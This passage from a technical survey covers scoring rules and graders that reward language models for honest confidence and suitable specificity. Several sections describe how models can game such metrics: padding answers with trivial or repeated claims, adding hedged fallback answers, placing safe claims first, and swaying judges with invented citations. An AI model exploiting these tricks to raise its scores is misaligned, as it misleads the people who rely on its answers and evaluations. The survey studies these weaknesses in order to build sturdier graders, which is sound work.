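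Those models were small and have since been replaced. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 larger models on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of a silver shortage, and let them search an archive of older articles. No model's 90% ranges contained the true answer at least 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%.

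The quantities ranged from fractions to numbers above 100,000, so the largest ones would have dominated the average of an ordinary interval score. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore applied the score to logarithms, which keeps the rule proper because taking logarithms preserves the order of the numbers. Coverage alone would not have shown that GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage (74.6% against 75.3%), or that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges that still often missed.

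All of the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so the widths carried some information about the models' uncertainty. But coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. The researchers tested only models with knowledge cutoffs before September 2025, so that the answers could not be in their training data. Newer models may do better.

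### Choosing from a fixed list of answers

A grader may want a choice among replies such as "certain", "fairly sure" and "no idea" instead of a number. In *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, Lambert and Shoham (2009) worked out when payments that depend only on the chosen answer and on what turns out to be true can make the truthful choice the best one.

The main limitation is that no payment scheme can make everyone truthfully answer some questions about their confidence. Suppose a grader asks, "Are you at least 90% sure whether this claim is true or false?" People who give the claim a probability of 0.05 or 0.95 should say yes, and people who give it 0.50 should say no. The expected payment for each answer is linear in the probability, so the difference between the two payments is too. If yes pays more on average at both 0.05 and 0.95, it also pays more on average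 at 0.50.

Splitting "yes" into "surely true" and "surely false" solves the problem, because each answer then covers an unbroken range of probabilities. Certainty-based marking has this form. Similarly, a grader who checks only the true date can't elicit an honest reply to "Do you know when Einstein was born?" Requiring people who say "yes" to name the date fixes this.

With more than two outcomes, the beliefs that call for each answer must form regions with flat boundaries. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* extends Lambert and Shoham's result by describing these regions as a *power diagram*, which is like a map that assigns each address to its nearest post office, with an adjustment for each office. The rule "give the most specific level with a probability of at least 0.75" meets this requirement because its boundaries are flat, lying where one level's probability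 equals 0.75. The rule "say you are unsure if your probabilities are spread out by more than 2 bits" has a curved boundary, so it does not meet the requirement.

The same work also gives a short proof about a scheme for paying online workers that Shah and Zhou proposed in 2015. The grader starts with a small sum, multiplies it by 1/t for each correct answer, leaves it unchanged for each skipped question, and pays nothing if any answer is wrong. Giving an answer that has probability p of being correct multiplies the expected payment by p/t, so a worker should answer exactly when p is above t. It is the only scheme with this threshold that pays nothing to someone whose every attempted answer is wrong. But because one mistake removes the whole payment, almost every language model would score zero on a test with thousands of questions.

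### Rewarding models for correct answers and honest confidence

Developers can also use proper rules as rewards in training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state an answer and a confidence. They gave it 1 point if the answer was correct and subtracted the Brier loss whether or not it was. With confidence r, the reward is 2r − r² for a correct answer and −r² for a wrong one. This equals the sum of threshold bets described above.

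An honest model with probability p of being right earns p² on average. This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence. The log score can't replace the Brier term. With natural logarithms, an answer with an accurate stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately false answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded proper rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

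They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. *Calibration error* in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
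|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. The error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, but it was less than half the error from training for correctness alone.

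HotpotQA accepts only answers that match the reference, so the model couldn't gain by being vague. If the grader accepted any true answer, the expected reward in the birth date example would be 0.25 for the day, 0.64 for the year, 0.90 for the decade and 0.98 for the century, so the vaguest claim would again score highest. A grader could instead multiply the whole reward by the claim's specificity. The four values would then be 0.25, 0.35, 0.32 and 0.18, making the year the best claim, and stating honest confidence would still be best at every level. This version also passes both tests. It requires more confidence than the baseline-relative log score, since the day becomes the best claim only when its probability is above 0.59. Both scores need a starting window.

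*SanSi* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to the answer it chose. That probability is how often the model picks the answer, and the training method treats the deduction as fixed when it adjusts the model's probabilities. On average, the adjustments therefore reduce the Brier loss, scaled by one half. The same reward would be improper if the model could state any confidence it liked, because it would score best by stating 0. In three training runs, calibration error was 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for ordinary supervised training, and accuracy was about the same.

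Proper scoring rules all give the best expected score for reporting the probability you believe, but training with different rules can still produce different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five rules to train GPT-OSS-120B to predict news events and tested it on 965 yes-or-no questions.

| Training reward | Brier loss | Calibration error |
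|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), mostly low thresholds | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), mostly thresholds near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five scoring rules helped, and Beta(8,8) helped least. Only 28.5% of the events happened, so many honest forecasts would be well below 0.5, where Beta(8,8) hardly distinguishes one probability from another. That is a plausible explanation for its poor calibration, though Turtel and colleagues trained with most of the rules only once. When they repeated the training for the Brier and log scores, small differences in overall performance varied from run to run, but the Brier-trained model consistently used more of the relevant information, and the log-trained model's forecasts consistently contained less random variation.

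### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a rule that deliberately isn't proper. The grader adds "I don't know" to the options of a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability the model gives to each. The *Distributional Correctness Score* is

(probability of the right option − total probability of the wrong options) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

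The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 0. Burns compares two models that both give the right option 40%. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Both would have the same accuracy, although the second is less likely to mislead anyone.

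Burns argues that questions of fact have one definite answer, so asking a model how often each option is correct makes no sense. But a model that hasn't memorized the answer is still uncertain about it, as Damani and colleagues point out, and users benefit from knowing how uncertain.

The score also rewards models for misstating that uncertainty. If the most likely option has probability b of being right, and a model puts a share m of its probability on that option and the rest on "I don't know", its expected score is m²(2b − 1). This is highest at m = 1 when b is above one half and at m = 0 when b is below. A model that gives four options honest probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 has an expected score of 0.04, but it would have 0.40 if it claimed to be certain of the first. The best policy is therefore the same as under a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Changing the weights on right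 and wrong options moves the threshold, but the best m is still either 0 or 1.

Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks, and on half the benchmarks all six had negative average scores. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. These low scores don't necessarily mean the models were badly calibrated, because the student who gives four options honest probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 would expect to score −0.27.

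## Measuring the specificity of free text

To score free text by its level of detail, a grader has to place each reply on an answer ladder and decide whether the reply is true. The grader can make mistakes in either step, and answerers can exploit the predictable ones.

### Dates and places

The wording of a date usually shows how specific it is, so Ellinger and Groh wrote a parser, a program with fixed rules, to read replies about births and deaths. It recognizes days, seasons, years, decades and centuries, as well as phrases such as "the early 1870s", and uses words such as "born" and "died" to find the right event. The researchers checked 25 of its results by hand and found no mistakes.

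Places take more work, because the word "Munich" doesn't show that the city is in Germany. A small language model picks out the places in a reply, then another program looks up their region, country and continent in Wikidata. In one example, a reply gives a woman's birthplace as North Rhine-Westphalia and then, "more precisely", as her family home in Munich. Munich is in Bavaria, so the two claims conflict, and the scoring gives no credit for such a reply even though both places are in Germany.

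In an audit of 25 random replies, the programs handled 21 correctly from start to finish. A separate audit of 40 replies found four lookup errors, all in replies from models not yet trained to adapt their level of detail. Two of the errors made a correct answer count as wrong. The researchers then searched all their saved results and corrected 442 of them. The corrections reversed the ranking of the trained and untrained versions of one model, Gemma, on questions about places.

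The value of each level is also an average, so every correct country earns about 0.50. Naming Luxembourg would earn no more than naming the United States, even though Luxembourg rules out more cities.

### Placing replies in a taxonomy

Ladders for animals, buildings or tools can come from a *taxonomy*, a tree of classes. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues use taxonomies in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) to grade models that describe pictures in their own words. They place each reply in the tree and compute the precision and recall used in hierarchical F-scores.

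For a photograph of a train, the answer "a mode of transport" has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75, which gives an F1 score of 0.86. For a photograph of Stirling Castle, the wrong answer "Château de Ranrouët", a different castle, scores 0.83 on all three measures. The false answer scores almost as well as the true but vague one because the two castles share most of their levels.

The number of levels depends partly on arbitrary choices made in building the tree. For everyday objects, the researchers derived their taxonomy from Wikidata and kept the longest path whenever several led to the same class. They note that even the expert classification of species is more finely divided in some branches than in others. Under level-by-level scoring with a threshold of at least one half, this unevenness changes the average score but not the best reply.

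Finding the right class for a reply is harder than computing the score. The researchers' best method uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to find the ten class names most similar to the reply. If any of them appears in the reply word for word, the method chooses it. Otherwise it searches the reply for the other class names, then for shared phrases of two to four words. If several candidates remain about equally likely, it looks for a broader class that contains them.

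They tested the method on 416 replies they had placed in the species taxonomy by hand. It chose exactly the right class for 47.1% of them, compared with 17.5% for exact matching. Its average F1 score was 0.80, so most mistakes were near misses, but a near miss can still change whether a reply counts as true.

The method also always returns a class, so a designer has to remove abstentions beforehand. It gives priority to the most specific match, so it would presumably count "a bird, possibly a field sparrow" as "field sparrow".

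Despite these errors, the scores showed differences that exact matching had hidden. On photographs of species, the model LLaVA came last under exact matching but had high precision, because its replies were often vague but seldom false. GPT-4 led on most other measures but not on precision or F1, because it gave more specific answers that were wrong.

### Estimating detail from wording

*Granuscore* measures specificity without needing a taxonomy for each question. It uses a language model trained on WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. The model places each phrase in a space where general concepts lie near the center and specific ones lie further out. A program trained on GRANOLA's answer ladders then converts the phrase's distance from the center and its similarity to 999 fixed reference entities into a score from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more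 specific phrases. A sentence's score is the average of its phrases' scores.

For example, "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing "San Diego" with "California" raises the score to 40, and replacing it with "the United States" raises it to 55. The table shows how often several methods correctly order two GRANOLA answers.

| Method | Answers to the same question | Answers to any questions |
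|---|---|---|
| Word count | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| Depth in WordNet | 67.3% | 58.1% |
| Rating by GPT-4.1 mini | 81.6% | 76.8% |
| Granuscore | 89.0% | 83.8% |

WordNet could place only 17.6% of the answers because its fixed vocabulary covers little free text. Granuscore put 74% of the ladders in exactly the right order.

Granuscore ignores the question, which is a drawback in a grading tool. Replacing "Tony Hawk" with "a skateboarder" in the sentence about the United States raises the score from 55 to 75. But anyone who asked where Tony Hawk was born already knows his name, so the two replies are equally informative. An answerer could make a reply look more specific by repeating names from the question or adding irrelevant ones.

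Granuscore also does not measure whether a reply is correct. Across 16,689 questions from four tests, the average score was 66.0 for wrong replies, 69.6 for correct ones and 72.5 for abstentions. Lower scores mean more specific wording, so wrong replies were the most specific on average, and a reward for specificity alone would tend to favor them.

### Agreement between judges

Another option is to ask people or language models which of two replies is more specific. Ellinger and Groh had two annotators compare 200 pairs of replies, with the choices "A finer", "B finer", "same", "not comparable" and "abstention present". They told the annotators to ignore whether the replies were true.

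They agreed on 68% of the pairs. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) adjusts for chance agreement, so that 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Here κ was 0.55, which implies that they would have agreed on about 29% of the pairs by chance. The task is difficult partly because some replies can't be ranked against each other by specificity. "A French author" and "an eighteenth-century writer" both narrow the possibilities, but neither implies the other.

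The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, matched these labels on 73.5% of the pairs (κ = 0.62). The next table covers only the 162 pairs that people could put in order or call equal. Its first row shows how a program that always answers "same" would perform.

| Method | Agreement with the final labels | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Always "same" | 49% | 0 |
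| Granuscore | 58% | 0.26 |
| Word count | 64% | 0.38 |
| Granuscore and word count combined | 70% | 0.48 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75% | 0.57 |

Word count did better than Granuscore here, although it was close to chance on GRANOLA's ladders. Those ladders consist of short phrases, while the annotators compared whole sentences, in which extra words often add detail. But length is easy to inflate, so a grader that relied on it would soon reward padding.

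GPT-6 Luna was much better at judging truth. Given a ladder of accepted answers, it agreed with a human annotator on 92.7% of 96 replies (κ = 0.87). The two tests used different samples, so 92.7% and 73.5% are only roughly comparable. The ladder was not always enough to judge truth. The annotator searched the web for 12 of 136 replies and changed the label of eight, partly because GRANOLA's ladders can omit valid coarse answers.

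Level-by-level scoring depends mainly on the easier judgment. Once a question has a ladder, the grader needs only a true-or-false verdict on each level that the reply asserts. Suppose each verdict has a probability e of being wrong, whether the level is right or wrong. A level that has probability p of being right then appears right with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. This exceeds the threshold t only when

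p > (t − e) / (1 − 2e)

If e is 0.07, a nominal threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.79, and one of 0.90 becomes 0.97. If e reaches 0.10, naming a level at a threshold of 0.90 gains nothing, even if the level is certain to be right. High thresholds therefore require very accurate graders.

With a flat penalty, the grader must also judge how detailed a true reply is, and mistakes in that judgment favor vague replies. For the beliefs in the birth date example and a penalty of 0.5, the expected score is 0.33 for the year and 0.32 for the decade. If the grader confuses the two levels a quarter of the time when the reply is true, the year's average credit falls from 0.54 to about 0.50, while the decade's rises from 0.36 to about 0.41. The expected scores become 0.30 for the year and 0.36 for the decade, so the decade is the better reply.

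Some judges sort replies into categories instead of comparing them. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) uses a language model to check labels for pictures, with categories that include "Wrong" and "Generic". The model under test sometimes gave the scientific name of a broad group, which looks more precise than the everyday name but conveys no more information. The judge correctly classed these labels as "Generic". A measure based on word rarity or length could easily rate them as more specific than the everyday names.

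### What people accept as a good estimate

A grader who assigns every reply to the correct level of specificity must still decide what each level is worth. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to rank estimates in three studies. The rankings fitted a model in which people add up an estimate's accuracy and informativeness, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other.

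*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) describes a question about how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. The answer was 159. People who knew this chose between the estimates "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and 90% preferred the first, although only the second contained the truth. Any rule that scores every false answer below every true one would rank the two estimates the other way. The interval score, which penalizes a miss by how far the truth lies outside the range, gives the first estimate the better score if the ranges are meant to contain the truth less than 92.5% of the time.

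Yaniv and Foster explain such choices by dividing the error, measured from the midpoint of the range, by the range's width. An estimate of "120 to 140" misses 159 by about 1.5 times its width. "130 to 132" misses by 14 times its width, so it seems worse even though its midpoint is closer. On this view, listeners use the width of a range to judge roughly how large an error to expect.

People also produce estimates this way. In the 1997 experiments, 44 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions by choosing one of several scales, such as decades or centuries, and marking an interval on it. Their intervals contained the truth 55% of the time. A different group, asked for ranges they were 95% confident contained the answer, gave ranges that were no wider and contained the truth only 43% of the time. The median student in that group would have needed ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%.

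Listeners' preferences can encourage false precision. Yaniv and Foster point out that a listener can see at once how informative an estimate is, but often learns much later whether it was right. A grader who knows the answer can check both at once, so listeners' preferences are a poor guide to how much credit a false detail should earn.

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people reporting from memory adjust the coarseness of their answers to balance accuracy and informativeness. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that when people knew too little to give an answer that was both safe and informative, they often gave one more precise than their confidence justified, even though they could have been as coarse as they liked. They could avoid this conflict when "don't know" was an option. A test that accepts coarse answers should therefore still let people abstain.

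### A formula for good guesses

Philosophers have tried to describe the same trade-off exactly. A rule that rewarded only probability would make "Some country will win the world cup" an excellent guess, as *Guessing as Compression* points out. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, propose that a guess has the expected value

P × J^Q

where P is its probability of being true and Q is the share of possible answers that it rules out. J is at least 1 and expresses how much the guesser values informativeness. A false guess is worth nothing.

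In their example, Latif has to choose between four law schools. Past choices suggest probabilities of 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. The table shows the value of four guesses.

| Guess | P | Q | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.25 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
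| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Naming all four schools is best when J is below 1.67, three when it is between 1.67 and 2.80, two when it is between 2.80 and 10.25, and Yale alone when it is above 10.25. The formula also explains why "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is an odd guess. That guess rules out as many schools as "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" but is less likely to be true.

As a scoring rule, this is a size discount like those for set-valued predictions, with the same weaknesses. Naming every school still earns 1 point, and a wrong guess loses no points. Dorst and Mandelkern don't recommend a particular J, because they want to explain which guesses are reasonable, and reasonable people can value informativeness differently. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) revises their account but also measures specificity by the number of answers a guess rules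 out.

Counting answers works for a choice among four law schools but not for a birth date in a 1,000-year window, where naming the decade already rules out 99% of the days. For the beliefs in the birth date example, the decade is the best guess for any J from about 1.6 to 200 million, and the day is best only if J has more than 200 digits.

Logarithms solve this problem, but they can still misstate how useful a detail is. Giving a train's departure to the minute instead of the hour narrows the time 60-fold, and so does adding the second. Both steps earn the same credit, although only the first helps a passenger. Similarly, the day makes up nearly half of the scale for birth dates, whether the reader needs it for a form or only wants to know which century Einstein was born in. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their score doesn't account for these differences in context.

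Dorst and Mandelkern give another reason to separate usefulness from information in the technical sense. Learning that Latif chose NYU would be more surprising than learning that he chose Yale, so it carries more information, about 3.1 bits compared with 1.4. But both completely answer the question of where he will go. A log score that used the same baseline probabilities would give a higher score to a correct "NYU". That makes sense in a test of knowledge, because predicting an unlikely choice takes more evidence, but the higher score doesn't show that the answer is more useful.

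They also argue that a detail has value only if it helps answer the question. "Yale, and it's cold in London today" contains more information than "Yale" but is no better as a guess. A grader can apply this by fixing the ladder for each question in advance and ignoring true details that aren't on it.

### Several answers in one reply

An answerer who writes "York or Bath" may hope the grader notices only the correct city. To prevent this, Ellinger and Groh treat conflicting alternatives as impossible to evaluate, so the reply loses a point even if one of the cities is correct. This is harsh, because naming two possible cities can narrow the possibilities more than naming the correct country.

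*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) uses a milder defense in its test of questions about Wikidata facts. If a reply contains a list or is longer than four words, a separate program extracts the answer without access to the correct one, so it can't search the list for it. The grader then compares the extracted answer strictly with the accepted names. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0.

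A test can also control the format of the answers. In *AusClinBench* (2026), Epstein asked 28 models 142 questions about Australian medical rules and made them fill in named fields, with an explicit option to decline. A reply counts as correct only if every field matches the key exactly. A list or hedged answer therefore can't count as correct, and the grading doesn't use a model.

Exact matching seldom marked an answer wrong only because of its wording. On the 24 questions with free-text fields, a program that standardized the wording would have changed only 20 of 458 wrong answers to right. But the format gives no credit for partial knowledge, and it doesn't stop models from inventing details. On five questions where the official guideline gives no instruction, 82% of the answers stated one anyway.

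### Empty answers and fallback claims

The opposite trick is to give a true answer that the question already implies, such as "an author" when asked who wrote a book. Under the ranking that Ellinger and Groh used for GRANOLA questions, such replies beat the four models on 75% to 93% of the questions before the researchers trained the models.

Their judge couldn't prevent this because its instructions were to accept any correct category, however broad. A better ladder would start with an answer slightly more specific than what the question implies, so that "an author" earns nothing. GRANOLA's ladders don't always do this. The coarsest answer for the author of *The Golden Gate* is "a novelist", which adds little beyond the fact that the book is a novel. Scoring against a baseline automatically gives no credit for claims the question implies, provided the grader assigns those claims a baseline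 probability of 1.

An answerer can also combine a risky detail with a safe fallback, as in "14 March 1879, or at least the 1870s". If the grader gives full credit when the day is right and credit for the decade when only the decade is right, this reply has an expected score of 0.61 under a flat penalty of 1, compared with 0.29 for the decade alone. Adding the day would raise the expected score even if the day had only a 0.05 probability of being right, because the fallback removes most of the risk.

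The remedy is to grade each reply on its most specific claim. Ellinger and Groh's parser does this by keeping the finest of several compatible dates, and their instructions for judging truth include the line "a hedged candidate is still an answer". A wrong date therefore still counts as wrong when the reply adds a disclaimer such as "but I'm not certain". The disclaimer can still help a reader, and a grader who wants to reward honest doubt can ask for a probability at each level of specificity.

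The score also depends on how much of the reply the grader reads. To reduce the effect of length, Ellinger and Groh graded only the first sentence of each reply in their tests beyond dates and places. They note that this can miss later qualifications and errors. A model given this rule could put a safe claim in the first sentence and its guesses in the next.

### Detail finer than the reference

A reply can also be more precise than the answer key. If Wikidata gives only a year of birth, the grader can't tell whether a full date is right. Ellinger and Groh mark such replies wrong, which discourages invented details but also penalizes correct details missing from the database. Ignoring the extra detail would avoid this, but would not penalize an invented day and month.

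Neither choice rewards true detail, so a designer who wants to do that has to look for a better source or drop the question. The problem should be rare for well-documented people, but ancient figures often have no recorded birthday, so a precise date for one of them is probably invented.

### Confident and detailed wording

Wording can influence a judge even without a deliberate trick. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that language-model judges favor longer replies, even when they are less clear or less accurate. Fake references and rich formatting sway both models and people. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes work in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the style.

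False detail is especially dangerous here because it resembles evidence. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests judges with pairs of replies in which the wrong one sounds more authoritative. In one pair, about charging a phone past 100%, the correct reply is that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cites an invented 2021 paper "by Sokolov et al." to claim that the phone dies. Another wrong reply calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death.

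Some judging instructions add to the problem. One prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) instructs the judge to consider the accuracy, helpfulness and "level of detail" of each reply, but not to let length influence the decision. It doesn't restrict credit for detail to details that are true. A model trained to score well with such a judge could learn to guess at specifics.

A judge with a reference answer needs to rely less on impressions, which may be one reason GPT-6 Luna judged truth well. Extracting the claim first, as Pham Van and Tran do with long replies, gives further protection because the comparison with the accepted answers then involves only a name, without the citation or confident phrasing around it.

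## Long answers graded claim by claim

A biography of Einstein may make fifty claims, most of them true and a few invented. A single grade for the whole text would hide this mix, so researchers split long answers into short claims and grade each one.

### Splitting an answer and checking the claims

The usual method for grading a long answer has three steps. A language model splits the text into claims, a search program looks for evidence about each one, and a model compares the claim with the evidence. FActScore (2023) applied this method to biographies, using Wikipedia as its evidence. Its score, *factual precision*, is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

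Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extended the method to other kinds of text. Their program, VeriScore, ignores advice, opinions and fiction, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and searches Google for each. This is slow, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims takes about 60 searches and model calls.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% and contradicted only 3%. The results neither supported nor contradicted the rest, and VeriScore counts those as unsupported too. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people independently labeled 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A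 penalty for unsupported claims would therefore also discourage true claims that are hard to find online.

Graders also have to decide how much one claim should contain. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the grader treats this as one claim, a wrong year makes all of it unsupported, as under a flat penalty. If the grader splits it, the population figure loses the date needed to check it. TriQua checks the whole sentence together but scores the population, the date and the exclusion separately, so a wrong year loses one point of three. On 157 biographies, its scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.09 for VeriScore. The improvement was small but consistent across five models.

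### Raising precision with trivial claims

Suppose an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, so its precision is S/T. Adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected precision to (S + p)/(T + 1), which is higher whenever p is above S/T. A claim that is 70% likely to be supported therefore raises the expected precision of an answer with 60% precision but lowers that of an answer with 90% precision. A claim that is certain to be supported never lowers the score, even if it conveys very little.

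Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that a model can easily raise its FActScore with obvious or repeated facts. They trained models to write biographies full of such facts. Mistral 7B scored 54.0% with normal biographies, 83.0% with obvious facts and 78.0% with repeated ones. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% with obvious facts.

Models also pad answers with trivial claims without being trained to do so. Amatya and colleagues asked one model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. Its answer disclaimed any knowledge of him, then described garden designers in general, and scored 0.93 on a measure close to precision. Five of the six models they compared included true but irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of their biographies. Removing claims that a language model judged irrelevant lowered these models' average precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on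 biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions. These drops are upper limits, because the judge often removed claims that people considered relevant.

### F1@K

LongFact, a 2024 collection of 2,280 prompts that call for long factual answers, came with a measure called *F1@K*. It combines precision, P = S/T, with a form of recall, R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall:

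F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is 0 if no claim is supported. When S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). The table uses K = 20.

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Ten informative claims | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The same ten, plus ten trivial truths | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Twenty informative claims | 14 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

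F1@K stops an answerer from scoring well with one safe claim, but a padded answer can still beat one with twenty informative claims.

The measure also encourages guessing. Until an answer has K supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score if its probability of being right is above S/(T + K), which is half the current score. With a score of 0.40, any claim that is more than 20% likely to be right is worth adding. Once the answer has K supported claims, the threshold rises to about the answer's precision. The measure also favors vague wording, because "born in 1879" and "born on 14 March 1879" each count as one claim and the first is more likely to be right.

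The choice of K has a large effect on the score. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 on LongFact with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies by one model at 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29. The two K values came from different groups of models.

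*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead. F1@K is still used, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

### Weighting claims by information and importance

CORE deals with padding by filtering the claims before the grader checks them. It gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the estimated probability of the claim given obvious facts about the topic, such as "this is a person". Among the sets of claims in which no claim implies another, it then selects the one with the greatest total weight. Precision is the share of the selected claims that are supported.

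With CORE's filter, Mistral's score fell from 83.0% to 36.2% for obvious biographies and from 78.0% to 21.9% for repetitive ones, but only from 54.0% to 49.6% for normal ones. GPT-2's score for obvious biographies fell to 0.7%. If an answer says that Michael Collins was a pilot and that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11, CORE normally keeps only the second claim, so the answer can't earn credit for the first if the second is wrong.

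However, the weights affect only which claims CORE selects. Each selected claim then counts equally, so "born in the 1800s" can score as high as a full birth date. CORE removes empty claims but still gives an unsure answerer a reason to be vague.

Later measures weight claims by how much they matter to the question. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, took model answers to 6,733 questions and removed or falsified the most important fact in each, such as by changing Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux. FActScore barely changed when the key fact was missing and fell by only about 5% to 7% when it was wrong. They propose computing precision from only the claims that a language model labels "vital". This catches the important errors, but an invented detail that the model labels less important does not lower the score.

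*MAD-Fact* (2025) keeps all the claims and divides the total weight of the true claims by the total weight of all claims, so a trivial claim with a weight near zero hardly changes the score. But like ordinary precision, the score gives no reason to include an important fact that the answerer is unsure about.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) replaces K with a list of reference facts from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers, weighted by these ratings, so claims that aren't on the list don't raise it. In an unweighted comparison of six models on LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims per reference fact and covered 44.4% of the facts. GPT-4o mini covered almost as many, 42.6%, with 5.2 claims per fact, and its precision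 was 10 points higher.

A reference list does not solve the problem of partial knowledge. The judge marks each fact as covered or not covered, so if the list contains "born on 14 March 1879", an answer that gives only the year presumably gets no credit for that fact.

### Replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, developed a method called *Selective Abstraction*, which makes doubtful claims less specific. It extends their earlier work on image hierarchies to long texts:

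1. The model writes an answer and splits it into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. It gives every claim a confidence score from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a sequence of vaguer versions. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe".
4. It scores its confidence in each version, taking its confidence in the original claim into account.
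5. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
6. It combines the selected claims into a readable text.

The fifth step applies the best policy under level-by-level scoring to each claim separately. This works only if each version of a claim implies the next, which was true of 96% of the 582 steps the researchers checked by hand. According to language-model judges, the final step fully preserved 96% of the selected claims.

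To measure how much detail remains, Goren and colleagues count how many entities fit each claim. If N entities of the same type exist and n of them fit the description, the claim's information is

1 − log(n) / log(N)

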